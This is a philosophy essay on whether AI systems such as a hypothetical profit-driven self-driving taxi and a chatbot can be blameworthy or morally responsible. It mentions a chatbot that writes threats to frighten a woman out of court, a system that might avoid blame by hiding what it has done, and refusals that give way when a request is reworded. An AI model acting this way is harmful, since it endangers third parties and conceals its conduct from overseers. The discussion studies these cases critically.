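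Tesber's only intrinsic desire on the road is for profit, so it has no desire to avoid killing people. Clause (b) also requires that the absence of this desire explain what Tesber did. Tesber would have stopped if it had wanted strongly enough not to kill people, but that counterfactual isn't enough to establish the explanation. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of crops that failed because the rains didn't come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would explain the failure by the aliens' not having come.

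Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. A nearby world differs only slightly from the actual one. An absence explains an outcome only if there are nearby worlds in which the missing thing is present and the outcome is different. Rain might easily have fallen, whereas the aliens were never a real prospect. James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, similarly holds that a failure to give someone a drug causes the death only if giving it was a serious possibility.

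Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber passes this test. Its designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, provided its design was flexible enough, or it could have acquired one by learning in a different environment. With that desire, it would have stopped or turned round. So the lack of the desire explains the killing, the killing shows a lack of good will, and Tesber is blameworthy for it. By the same reasoning, a healthcare robot that acts on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering shows partial good will, and a combat drone whose only desire is to kill people, whoever they are, shows ill will.

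In all of these examples, the philosophers stipulate what the system wants, but we have to find out what a real system wants. In the threatening-messages case, perhaps the chatbot was trying to satisfy its user and had no desire to spare the woman. The variant in which it refuses may be a nearby possible world where it does have that desire, but it might equally refuse because its training had penalised certain phrases. If so, we couldn't infer from the refusal whether concern for her was what the original chatbot lacked. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about how language models work.

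### Toddlers, dogs and rattlesnakes

Toddlers and dogs have desires too, and presumably none for the right or the good. If that is enough to make something blameworthy, a dog that mauls someone is as blameworthy as Tesber. Delon (2024) writes in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that we ordinarily see the children and dogs in a park as agents of some sort but are reluctant to hold them morally responsible.

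Altehenger and colleagues first reply that the test of nearby worlds excludes dogs and toddlers. Biology keeps them from acquiring anything as sophisticated as an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, so no nearby world contains a dog or toddler with that desire, and its absence explains nothing. Designers can, however, give an AI system such a desire.

This reply doesn't work as it stands. A second taxi might be built by a cruder method, so that nobody could have given it any concern for human life without starting from scratch, and it might run over the same man for the same profit. Under the test, Tesber is to blame and the second taxi is not, although both pursue the same thing in the same way. Indifference should not count as less of a fault just because it is harder to remove.

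The reply also causes trouble in human cases. Altehenger and colleagues say that even if Travis seems to be a psychopath, he can still be blameworthy in the attributability sense, and many philosophers agree. But suppose his lack of concern for others is as deeply rooted as a dog's limitations. Then the worlds in which he cares are just as remote, and he does not count as blameworthy under clause (b). Clause (a) would apply to a psychopath who wants others to suffer, but not to one who, like Travis, only wants the money.

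Their second reply is that even if toddlers and some animals did turn out to be blameworthy, this would be less troubling than it sounds, because blame in this sense involves no punishment. *Nonhuman Animals Are Morally Responsible* (2019) gives this some support. It argues from a quality-of-will account and from research on animals' abilities that some animals are sometimes responsible, even if the communication barrier makes it hard to hold them responsible. That may be right about clever social animals. But Altehenger and colleagues' own list of creatures that might cause the problem includes rattlesnakes, and calling a rattlesnake callous is a mistake even if the criticism is mild.

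A better answer would be that the snake has no idea of a person's life, so it can hardly be indifferent to one. If an agent must be able to represent what it disregards in order to show a bad quality of will, snakes and probably toddlers are excluded. The psychopath still qualifies, and so does the second taxi if it represents the man as a man and not just as an obstacle. The drawback is that Tesber no longer qualifies automatically. We know from its description that it detects a man, but not how much it understands about what it is about to do to him.

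### Is the result too strange?

Many people will find the idea of a blameworthy car so odd that they would reject a theory that implies it. Altehenger and colleagues answer that if their conclusion is absurd, their paper shows that either a serious account of blameworthiness or some very influential theories of desire must be false, which would be worth knowing. They are right, but this doesn't support their conclusion.

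They add that the conclusion is milder than it sounds, since it allows only negative judgement and disapproval, not adverse treatment. This should satisfy people who were put off by the idea of punishing a car or raging at one, but not those who think it is false to call a car "ruthless", which was the original worry about metaphor. The reply to that worry depends entirely on the theories of desire.

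The milder conclusion faces a different objection, that calling Tesber ruthless might amount to no more than calling a car unsafe. But an unsafe car does its job badly, while Tesber does its job very well by its owner's standards and is criticized for what it pursued and what it ignored.

### Motives that someone else installed

The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä argued in 2019 that robots can never be morally responsible, because others design their characters. On their view, robots cannot shed their preprogrammed attitudes, so "their goals and values are necessarily manipulated". Hakli and Mäkelä compare robots to people secretly manipulated into wrongdoing, a common example in debates about free will.

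Altehenger and colleagues point out that those debates usually concern basic desert, or whether someone deserves harmful blame simply for what they did. Someone can agree that manipulated agents don't deserve such blame and still find their conduct ruthless. If Hakli and Mäkelä mean to exclude attributability as well, Altehenger and colleagues reply that whether someone is ruthless doesn't depend on how they became that way. Travis may be ruthless because of an unfortunate upbringing or because evil neuroscientists interfered with him. Either history may make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless, so disapproval still fits. They also note that people start life with inborn desires and acquire others later, much as a learning system does.

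This is the most successful of the three replies. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, goes further, arguing that how a person came by her values is largely irrelevant to her responsibility, although he grants that people often soften toward an unlikable character once a novelist shows them the character's childhood. Altehenger and colleagues need only the weaker claim that origins don't affect attributability, and the softening may be a change in how people think the character should be treated, not in whether the character's values are attributable to them. But the reply fits poorly with their answer about toddlers. If Tesber is ruthless because of what it is like now, whatever its origins, it is hard to see why its ruthlessness should also depend on how easily its designers could have built it differently.

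### Care as weight: fairness in algorithms

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, also find something like regard for people in a machine, but they locate it in the machine's utility function, which represents how good or bad each possible result is by the machine's standards. On their account, fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes each group gets. This relative concern is part of the utility function and shows in the thresholds the decision-maker applies to different groups.

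Suppose a bank's program estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. It counts lending to someone who defaults as a loss of 3 and refusing someone who would have repaid as a loss of 2, so it minimises its expected loss by lending only when the probability of repayment is above 3/(3 + 2), or 60 per cent. If it counts a wrongful refusal as a loss of only 1 for applicants from one district, their threshold rises to 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. An applicant from that district with a 70 per cent chance of repaying then gets no loan, while someone with the same chance from anywhere else does. The program's estimates may be accurate, but it gives less weight to the harm of wrongly refusing people from that district.

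Altehenger and colleagues report that Babic and Johnson King don't think these algorithms make normative judgements in the ordinary sense. But Babic and Johnson King do think the algorithms tend to treat certain things as evaluatively significant, and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate when the resulting concern is problematic. They also think Arpaly and Schroeder's account doesn't apply to such algorithms, whereas Altehenger and colleagues apply it to more complete AI systems.

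The two papers support different responses mainly because they start from different ideas of what blame responds to. Babic and Johnson King begin with Strawson, for whom resentment and indignation respond to a breach of the demand for goodwill. If giving someone's interests too little weight breaches that demand, little more is needed to justify resentment. Altehenger and colleagues begin with Watson's other face of responsibility, the judgement of what an agent is like, so they need only show that Tesber is ruthless.

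The weight account has an advantage over the desire account because it allows for degrees, whereas the desire account starts with whether a desire is missing. Most harmful compliance probably involves too little weight. For example, a chatbot may give some weight to a third party's fear but more to its user's wishes. But a low weight in a program doesn't by itself make resentment fitting. The numbers in the example might express the bank's regard for the district rather than the program's. And on Strawson's view, one can accept that an agent showed too little regard and still exempt it from resentment, as people do with small children. Anyone who resents the program has to explain why it isn't exempt. Altehenger and colleagues don't have to, because an agent can be judged callous even if it is exempt from resentment.

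### Disapproval without sanction

Even the case for disapproval needs more than a theory of desire. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly treats free will as a descriptive matter of intentional agency, choice between alternatives and control over the resulting actions, and moral responsibility as a normative matter. On that account, an AI system with free will might eventually become a candidate for responsibility, but free will doesn't define responsibility. The claim that Tesber wants profit and has no desire to spare the man is likewise descriptive. It becomes a ground for blame only under Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, which Altehenger and colleagues call controversial and don't try to defend in full.

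If the definition holds, people can correctly judge whether some AI systems take fairness, respect and other people's lives seriously enough, and disapprove of those that don't. Altehenger and colleagues take no position on whether such a system deserves punishment, and they don't infer that it owes anyone a justification. They also decline to say whether sanctioning even Travis would be unfair if his upbringing had made him ruthless. They still want incentives, deterrence and compensation schemes to keep AI safe and repair the harm it does, and they allow that Tesber's designers and users may also be to blame.

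## The view that AI systems can be held responsible whatever they are like inside

Tesber, the self-driving taxi, counts as ruthless only if it really wants profit and has no desire to spare the man in the road. Some philosophers think people can hold a machine responsible without settling questions like these. They start from the ways people hold one another responsible, such as blaming, demanding explanations and imposing sanctions, and ask whether those practices still make sense when the target is a machine.

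### Responsibility as a process

*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) distinguishes two views of responsibility. On the first, responsibility is a property that an agent has or lacks regardless of what anyone thinks, and people who blame the agent are trying to detect it. On the second, responsibility is a process in which holding someone responsible comes first, and the facts about who is responsible depend mainly on people's responses, attitudes and practices.

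Tigard doesn't adopt either picture in its pure form, but he leans towards the process one. He asks which of Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility could apply to an AI system. He finds attributability an awkward fit, because it would be odd to trace a harmful act to an AI system's character, as people do when they call a man cruel. Accountability fits better, since people can restrict what a system does, correct it or rewrite it. He notes that people already fine corporations, though it is implausible that a corporation could respond to a fine as a person would. He also warns that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

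Tigard's view is almost the reverse of Altehenger and colleagues' view of Tesber, whose act they attributed to it while leaving sanctions aside. The difference is partly verbal, because Tigard keeps the corrective side of accountability but relaxes Shoemaker's requirement that the agent understand what anger demands of it. He acknowledges this departure from Shoemaker, who wrote about natural agents. An engineer can restrict or rewrite a system that understands nothing. So Tigard shows that people can do to AI systems some of what they do when they hold each other to account, but not that AI systems are accountable in Shoemaker's sense.

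### Champagne's objection

Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, replies that nobody can set aside the question of whether an agent is really responsible. He imagines that you are arrested for spying while on holiday in China, and interrogators ask you where a secret briefcase is. You don't know, but your denial sounds exactly like a spy's, and after a broadcast on state television more than a billion people blame you. Their blame can't give you knowledge of the briefcase. According to Champagne, robots likewise lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, even if their replies are indistinguishable from a person's.

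Champagne also thinks people care about the difference. Health officials in Quebec found that a woman who had worked as a nurse for 20 years was an impostor. It plainly mattered to people that she wasn't a real nurse, even if one could argue that she had done the job well and so her lack of credentials made no practical difference. He expects people to go on demanding real responsibility too.

Tigard (2021) replies in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* that he described the two pictures as extremes only to draw a clear distinction, and that most theorists probably combine them. He agrees that AI systems aren't candidates for the same sorts of responsibility as people, but claims that moral attitudes and practices come first and can adapt to communities that now contain artificial agents. He also points out that Champagne himself writes that once a jury has found someone guilty,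 that person is and was guilty, which sounds more like a process than a property.

The spy example refutes the view that enough blame makes its target blameworthy, but a defender of the process view doesn't have to hold that view. People who blame each other also have ways of discovering that they were wrong. The plea "She never had the briefcase" should end the blame, and the billion viewers would violate their own standards if they ignored it.

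But those standards also include exemptions, and "it's only a program" looks like a good one. Tollon asks whether people are justified in taking Strawson's objective attitude, in which they manage something instead of resenting it, towards AI systems that behave like agents. To answer him, a defender of the process view has to give people a reason to change their practices, not just show that they could.

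### What blame does when its target is a machine

Altehenger and Menges, two of the philosophers who made the Tesber argument, offer such a reason in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024). They ask what blame is good for, leaving aside whether machines are blameworthy. They were responding partly to the philosopher Christian List, who had suggested backing AI systems with assets or insurance so that the systems or their legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. They noticed that his proposal left out blame.

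Defenders of this view consider only systems that are agents in a minimal sense, with states that represent the world, states that work as goals, and the ability to act on both. They assume that people have a reason to extend blame to a kind of thing if blaming it would still serve enough of blame's useful purposes.

Some people think blame is useful because it gives the guilty the harm they deserve. Altehenger and Menges deny that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they also doubt that blame could harm a machine. To harm a machine, blame would have to cause it pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or lower its quality of life. Current systems plausibly feel nothing. Some may have desires, but supposing that these include a wish to escape blame takes a lot of anthropomorphism.

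Blame also changes what people do next, and the prospects of this working with machines are better. A machine might pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it if the complaints seemed justified. Or it might train on many blaming responses and then learn from new ones by itself. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle in principle, and even some advantages, because a machine has no weakness of will and a well-programmed one won't respond by blaming somebody else. That seems optimistic, since a system may learn to avoid blame without avoiding harm, for example by hiding what it has done.

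The protest function depends much less on what the machine is like. To protest, in this sense, is to put on record that someone should not have treated you or another person in a certain way. People protest against dictators who will never hear about it and slaveholders who died long ago. Pedestrians can therefore protest against a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over pedestrians' safety, even if the car can't understand the protest.

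Blame signals a commitment to norms. Someone who angrily tells a colleague that his racist joke is unacceptable also shows the victim and any bystanders that she opposes racism. Because such reactions are almost automatic, they are hard to fake, so other people can treat them as reliable evidence of her commitment. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who blames it shows solidarity with the customers it neglects, whether or not the robot notices.

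A moral conversation is harder to start if the machine has to take part. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems, including chatbots, can explain or justify their decisions, and are unsure whether they can ask for forgiveness. But people also discuss the wrongs of Nazis and slaveholders who can no longer answer, and this helps them reason about right and wrong. Blaming a car could start a similar conversation among people.

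Altehenger and Menges add a function of blame taken from Scanlon, which is to manage relationships. In an example based on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, an employer finds that his butler's staff plans are careless, so he gives the task to someone else. If an AI system did the butler's job and began neglecting the staff plans to search for bargains online, its users would stop relying on it. On Scanlon's account, the employer is blaming the butler, and Altehenger and Menges say the users are likewise blaming the system.

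They conclude that people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. This reason supports the act of blaming but is not evidence that the systems are blameworthy.

The comparison with slaveholders and dictators also obscures the fact that those people were blameworthy, which is partly why protesting against them makes sense to everyone who hears the protest. If protest only required that onlookers learn about the speaker's values, people could protest against an icy road. Altehenger and Menges can reply that a road has no priorities, while the car's goals rank speed above safety. This is a good reply, but it depends on a fact about the car's goals. If the car had no such priorities, perhaps because a faulty sensor had missed the pedestrian, the protest would be aimed at the wrong thing.

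Altehenger and Menges consider the possibility that no AI system will ever be blameworthy. The usual moral objection to blaming the innocent is that it hurts them unfairly, but this objection doesn't apply if blame can't hurt the target. Another objection is that the blame wouldn't be fitting, however useful it was. Altehenger and Menges don't claim to have answered this one, and they accept that blame is fully appropriate only if it is fitting and deserved as well as permissible.

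Blaming AI systems may do more harm to people than to the machines. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Altehenger and Menges agree that this worry is valid and may sometimes outweigh the reason to blame the machine. In other cases, they think, blaming the machine will shield no blameworthy person, or the victim will need support immediately while the real culprit is out of reach. Psychologists have begun to test how often blaming an AI system draws attention away from people.

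### Responsibility as reliable behaviour

Gogoshin (2021) draws a bolder conclusion from the same practices. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, she argues that some robots, if engineers could build them, really would be morally responsible. Her argument depends on what praise and blame can influence.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment is unpleasant, which gives him a reason to keep his promises in future. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not anyone resented it. In Gogoshin's view, the resentment adds an incentive alongside the moral reason and doesn't directly make the man more responsive to the moral reason. People can't see each other's motives and seldom ask about them unless something has gone wrong, so someone who helps only to impress bystanders gets the same approval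 as someone who cares.

She concludes that these practices reflect and cultivate the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require. A robot with that capacity would therefore be responsible. It would also be a member of the moral community if membership depends on responsibility, which is how she reads Strawson. She doesn't claim that it would have the rights of a person, or the moral autonomy of someone who acts directly for moral reasons.

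She also admits that blaming such a robot might create a "blame vacuum", because it couldn't feel guilt or be a real candidate for forgiveness, and angry people might look for a scapegoat. She proposes that institutions make amends on behalf of wrongdoers who can't, and she thinks some people need such institutions too.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what people can observe to what they respond to. An accident and an act of contempt may look identical, but, as Strawson pointed out, only the contempt merits resentment. Gogoshin is right that people have to guess at motives from behaviour, but they are still responding to the motive, and they take the resentment back if they find they guessed wrong.

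Her account also gives strange results for chatbots. She says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that responsibility requires, even though people treat them as responsible. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refuses nearly every harmful request would be responsible for a single lapse, while one that writes threats for anyone who asks would not be responsible. Anyone who wants to blame the second chatbot more needs a different basis for holding it responsible.

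### Sanction or repair

Tigard's proposal to hold AI systems responsible by restricting, correcting or rewriting them faces a simpler objection. A mechanic who repairs a lift isn't blaming it, and a critic can say that engineers who retrain a chatbot are only maintaining it.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses this problem for future military robots. It uses a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow in which an AI-directed weapon system deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Sparrow thinks nobody would deserve punishment for this, and that punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer.

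The essay argues that a robot useful in war would have to learn from criticism, so engineers should give it "machine guilt". This state represents that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and causes it to revise its evaluation of such actions. Guilt hurts people, and the pain may be part of how they improve, but machine guilt needn't hurt if the machine can improve without pain. The essay concedes that treatment that harms nobody isn't strictly punishment, so it uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation.

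The Gradient itself raises the option of instead building the robot to revise its evaluations as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. The choice would depend on how closely people want the practice to resemble human punishment. This makes the sanction optional, as someone who favours repair would say. Champagne pictures maximum-security prisons in which robot guards enforce "as if" sentences on inmates who display "as if" remorse, and thinks this would be a lot to accept in order to soothe human instincts.

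Correction can still work in different ways. An engineer might add a filter that blocks certain phrases, and the chatbot would stop producing them without registering that anything had been wrong. A system with something like machine guilt would change because it represented its own act as a wrong against someone. Correcting it would be much more like reproaching a person than repairing a lift. But telling which kind of correction had taken place would require knowing what the system was like inside.

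### Doing without blame

In a later paper, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame or be responsible in the sense that depends on quality of will. She argues that this matters less than people fear. She reduces the purposes that philosophers have found in blame to two broad aims, which are to reduce harm by encouraging responsible behaviour and to repair the harm that does occur. In her view, AI systems don't threaten either aim, and blame is often a poor way to achieve them.

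One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is the carmaker Toyota. In its early years, managers punished individual workers for mistakes, so workers hid them, and cars left the assembly line with multiple defects. The company later began to treat each reported mistake as useful information about the whole process, and it became known for quality. Air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change. For AI, she recommends controlling systems before they go into use. People with a legitimate stake should agree to a system's deployment, knowing what it does and how often it fails, and the system should serve the public interest.

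This undercuts much of the case for blaming machines. If there are better ways to change behaviour and repair harm, the possibility that blame might also work is only a weak reason to use it. But the Toyota example is about mistakes that nobody on the assembly line wanted to make. Someone who was deliberately frightened wants more than a lower error rate. Gogoshin counts apology and reconciliation as part of repair, and a better process provides neither.

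### Blaming the chatbot or reporting a fault

In the threatening-messages case, the woman could report to the company that its chatbot writes threats on request, or she could blame the chatbot. The report is more likely to change what the chatbot does, because it can include the messages as evidence and reaches people who can retrain the model. An angry message to the chatbot may affect its next reply but usually doesn't change the underlying model. If the developer later uses that message in training, the message has worked as a fault report.

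A fault report does not do everything that blame does. A fault is a failure to work as intended, and this chatbot did what its user asked. If the company's rules had allowed such messages, there might have been no fault to report, but the woman could still have complained that the messages used her fear to keep her out of court. By blaming someone, she protests against this, and a friend who joins in shows her that he is on her side. Altehenger and Menges describe these two functions of blame, protest and signalling.

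She can do the same by blaming the man, who wanted to frighten her, and perhaps the company. Either could understand her and make amends. Blaming the chatbot would help most when she couldn't reach anyone else. For instance, she and her sister might find the drafts on a shared computer, and the sister might tell the chatbot, in front of her, that what it had written was vile. Even then, the sister could say this to her instead.

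Neither blaming the man nor reporting a fault lets the woman say that the chatbot itself disregarded her. To find out whether it did, someone would have to look at how the chatbot came to write the messages.

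## The view that no sense of responsibility fits today's language models

The chatbot wrote the threatening messages one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the language model assigned a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw picked one. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a system working this way can't be morally responsible for anything it writes. He doesn't distinguish the three senses of responsibility, but he denies that the model has commitments of its own, which all three seem to require. If it has no commitments, the messages express nothing it stands for, it has no reasons to give for them, and it makes no more sense to demand regard from it than from a printer.

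Keshet argues that the random draw of tokens adds unpredictability without adding an author, though the draw is easy to mistake for a choice. A token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is its score and *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator picks. Suppose the chatbot's answer can start with only two tokens, one that begins the messages, with a score of 2, and one that begins a refusal, with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the chatbot starts on the messages 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time. If the operator sets the program to always take the highest-scoring token, the chatbot starts on the messages every time. On this account, the original case and its variant, in which the chatbot refuses, could be two draws from the same model.

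Keshet is right about that, but the random draw matters less than his title suggests. If the model always picked the top token, there would be no randomness, and Keshet still wouldn't think it any more of an agent. The model also keeps its tendencies despite the draw. If a man would write threats for a friend three times out of four, depending on his mood, people would think badly of him even on a day he happened to refuse.

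### Commitments of one's own

So the weight falls on commitments. Keshet's argument runs like this:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments.
2. Taking on commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's acts as one's own.
3. An agent with these abilities has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, the family that includes nearly all language models, lack these abilities.
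5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. If someone looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog in it, the thought is about a dog, and the thinker is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet calls the thinker's kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's kind derived. The other ability lets a person who makes a promise see later that she has broken it, and either own up or try to justify it. Someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure has caused harm without committing to anything.

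Keshet's evidence for the fourth step comes mostly from how developers build language models. A model learns to predict the next token in human writing, and a model trained only on text learns words only through their relations to other words. Keshet draws on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols doesn't amount to understanding them, and on Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", the puzzle of how symbols could have meaning without depending on an outside interpreter. He adds that a model may produce a statement that people ought to keep promises, and later one that justifies breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

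Keshet extends this to models that write out intermediate steps. Such a model may generate several candidate answers and keep the most common one, but he denies that it has weighed them as competing reasons. On his view, the line about frightening the woman out of going to court in the chatbot's stated reasoning was just more text.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, but this isn't true of chatbots. After the first stage of training, developers usually have the model generate answers and then reward or penalise them, so its own answers affect how it later behaves. That doesn't prove that it has commitments, but it does mean that "it only learned to predict text" is an incomplete description. People also contradict themselves about promises, and researchers can test whether a model can notice and settle its own contradictions.

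Keshet also says that producing an output involves no self-reference. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reviews experiments that point the other way. Models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way could describe that tendency when asked. In work by Jack Lindsey, models could sometimes, but not reliably, report a concept he had inserted into their internal activity.

Fenoglio still denies that models have commitments, for a reason that no such experiment could refute. In Fenoglio's view, making a commitment requires having a place in a practice where others can challenge what you say and sanction you for it. That is a position people hold, like being a party to a contract, and a system can't gain it by becoming more skilled.

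### Would the same step rule out brains?

A brain also takes in signals and sends signals out, and a neuroscientist could in principle describe the whole process as neurons firing. If a complete description in terms of inputs, outputs and probabilities showed that a system wasn't an agent, nobody would be an agent. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. In their example, which Semler (2025) quotes in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, someone argues that a piano can't produce harmony because it's only a set of hammers striking strings.

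Keshet doesn't discuss brains, but two of his points bear on them. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical. He also responds to functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a machine with the right organisation would have beliefs. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system.

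This is enough to exempt brains from the argument, since a brain can be a mechanism and still have intrinsic intentionality, and a model lacks it for some reason other than being a mechanism. But then describing the model as a mapping from inputs to outputs does not by itself show that it lacks intrinsic intentionality. The whole argument rests on the claim that the model's states mean nothing to the model. Keshet relies on Searle and Harnad for this claim, and philosophers have been disputing Searle's argument since 1980.

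The answer to functionalists also doesn't apply to most of them, because they care about what happens between input and output, not just about whether the two match. If some state inside a model held it to a course of action and made it correct departures from that course, as a commitment does in a person, a functionalist would count that state as a commitment. Keshet would have to explain why it wasn't one.

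### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing could matter to a machine because it doesn't feel anything. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which donate to charity, betray friends and threaten people just as we do, but feel no guilt, empathy or pain. She thinks algorithms are a partial, real-life version of them, because they make decisions that help and harm people but have no experiences.

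Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain and doesn't know what she is complaining about. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries is only following an instruction, and the strain in that person's arms isn't a reason for it. Véliz writes that for a system that feels nothing, values can be no more than "items on a list", perhaps with a number attached to each.

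Véliz doesn't claim that feeling is enough for full moral agency. She agrees that psychopaths lack it, even though they feel pleasure and pain. She suggests that a dulled sense of pain may be part of their problem, because psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But this correlation doesn't show that feeling pain is necessary for understanding why hurting people is wrong.

Véliz's examples are older systems that rank job applicants or find poor people to whom for-profit colleges can advertise. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it differently. But chatbots do change their answers when users give them reasons. Véliz can reply that a system which feels nothing can't feel the force of a reason, however it responds to the words. Her argument would then depend entirely on the claim that chatbots feel nothing.

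The lack of sentience is a better argument against some kinds of responsibility than against others. Véliz says that algorithms can't act from ill will because they aren't sentient, but she uses Nomy Arpaly's definition of ill will as responsiveness to sinister reasons. Arpaly also counts indifference to morally relevant facts as a lack of good will. Neither definition mentions feelings, and Altehenger and colleagues used a later book by Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder to argue that Tesber, the self-driving taxi, really is ruthless. Véliz needs the further premise that an agent can't be responsive or indifferent to anything unless it feels. Her best support for it is a remark by Shoemaker that a creature without emotions would have no reason to prefer one option to another.

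### What a zombie could understand

Jen Semler denies that premise in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). The paper examines four abilities that moral agency seems to require and argues that an agent could have each of them without any conscious experience.

Action is the easiest to have without feeling. Acting takes beliefs and desires, but believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and most theories of desire don't require feeling either. Moral concepts are the next easiest. A creature that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain, but it could know what causes pain, how pain changes people's behaviour, and that people in pain want it to stop. We use this outside view when we think about other people's pain.

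An agent must also respond to moral reasons, which means noticing them, giving them weight and acting differently because of them. Semler accepts that feelings often help people do this, but points out that feelings such as fear also mislead people, and that people sometimes have to decide against what they feel.

Moral understanding is the hardest of the four. Semler follows the philosopher Alison Hills in treating it as a set of skills, such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and working out what follows in a similar case. Véliz thinks these skills aren't enough without some experience of pleasure and pain to build on. Semler replies that ordinary experience doesn't extend as far as this suggests. Having been sad doesn't entitle someone to claim they understand depression, and people know it's wrong to make an octopus suffer without having any idea what its suffering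 is like. So Semler doubts that people's understanding in these cases comes from experience.

The octopus example is less convincing than the others. People may not know what an octopus feels, but they know what suffering is and could be extending that knowledge to the octopus. Semler admits that nobody has ever met an agent with moral understanding and no experience, so the claim that one is possible is partly speculation. Semler also makes a large concession about accountability, which is that the argument won't persuade anyone whose theory of responsibility centres on emotions, such as Strawson or Shoemaker. Semler's unfeeling agent might pass Shoemaker's test of regard for others, because it could treat their interests as reasons, but it's less clear that it could understand what an angry person was demanding of it.

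In the thesis, Semler argues that existing systems are neither moral nor agents, because they lack beliefs, desires and intentions and show only minimal moral competence. Part of the argument concerns Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Being able to treat a thing this way isn't enough to show that it has them, since volcanoes would then have desires. Requiring that there be no other way to explain its behavior might exclude people, since biology could in principle explain what they do. Semler instead asks whether talk of mental states is useful, and concludes that existing systems don't pass this test. The thesis dates from January 2025 and discusses models such as GPT-4, so its conclusions about "existing" systems concern an earlier generation.

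### Breaking a norm and merely failing

If feeling isn't required, there may be a way to check for commitments from the outside. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, starts from the idea that an agent can be committed to a norm it breaks, as people are when they know they do too little about climate change. What distinguishes them from people who don't care is that they accept criticism and try to do better. Crossing commitment with conduct gives four possibilities:

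| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to the norm** | Moral agent, praiseworthy | Accountable agent, blameworthy on the face of it |
| **Not committed to the norm** | Mere conformance, no praise | Incompetent system, not accountable |

Fleig-Goldstein proposes finding out which row a system belongs in by changing its circumstances and watching whether it adapts. This ability to adapt is called meta-reflection, and it means continuing to do as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. Of two people who don't eat meat, one might give in whenever a restaurant has nothing else on the menu, and the other only when starving on a desert island. Both have a commitment, but the second person's is stronger if everything that would break it would also break the first person's, and not the other way round.

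In the threatening-messages case, the norm might be not to help anyone frighten another person out of going to court. A chatbot that refuses belongs in the left-hand column, but a single refusal doesn't show which row it belongs in. The man could say that the messages are for a play, claim that the woman is dangerous, or ask for one harmless-looking sentence at a time. If the chatbot complies the first time he rewords the request, its refusal was mere conformance. Fleig-Goldstein cites Millière's criticism that current training often produces only such "shallow alignment".

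The chatbot that writes the messages has violated the norm, but it is blameworthy only if it was committed to the norm and failed for a reason that doesn't destroy its competence. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes three kinds of failure with the example of a driver who misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was overtaking dangerously at that moment, the failure is excusable. If the driver was upset about work, it is forgivable, and the driver deserves a ticket. If the driver is drunk, and then does the same thing twice more, the driver isn't competent and should lose the licence. When the chatbot says it should have declined, its competence should be judged by how it handles the next such request. If it apologised and then wrote more threats, it would be incompetent, like the drunk driver.

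The answer also depends on which norm one tests. Fleig-Goldstein allows that a system can be committed to any goal, good or bad. A chatbot that overcomes every obstacle to give its user what he wants is committed to pleasing users and does well on that norm. It could be strongly committed to him without being at all committed to the person he harms.

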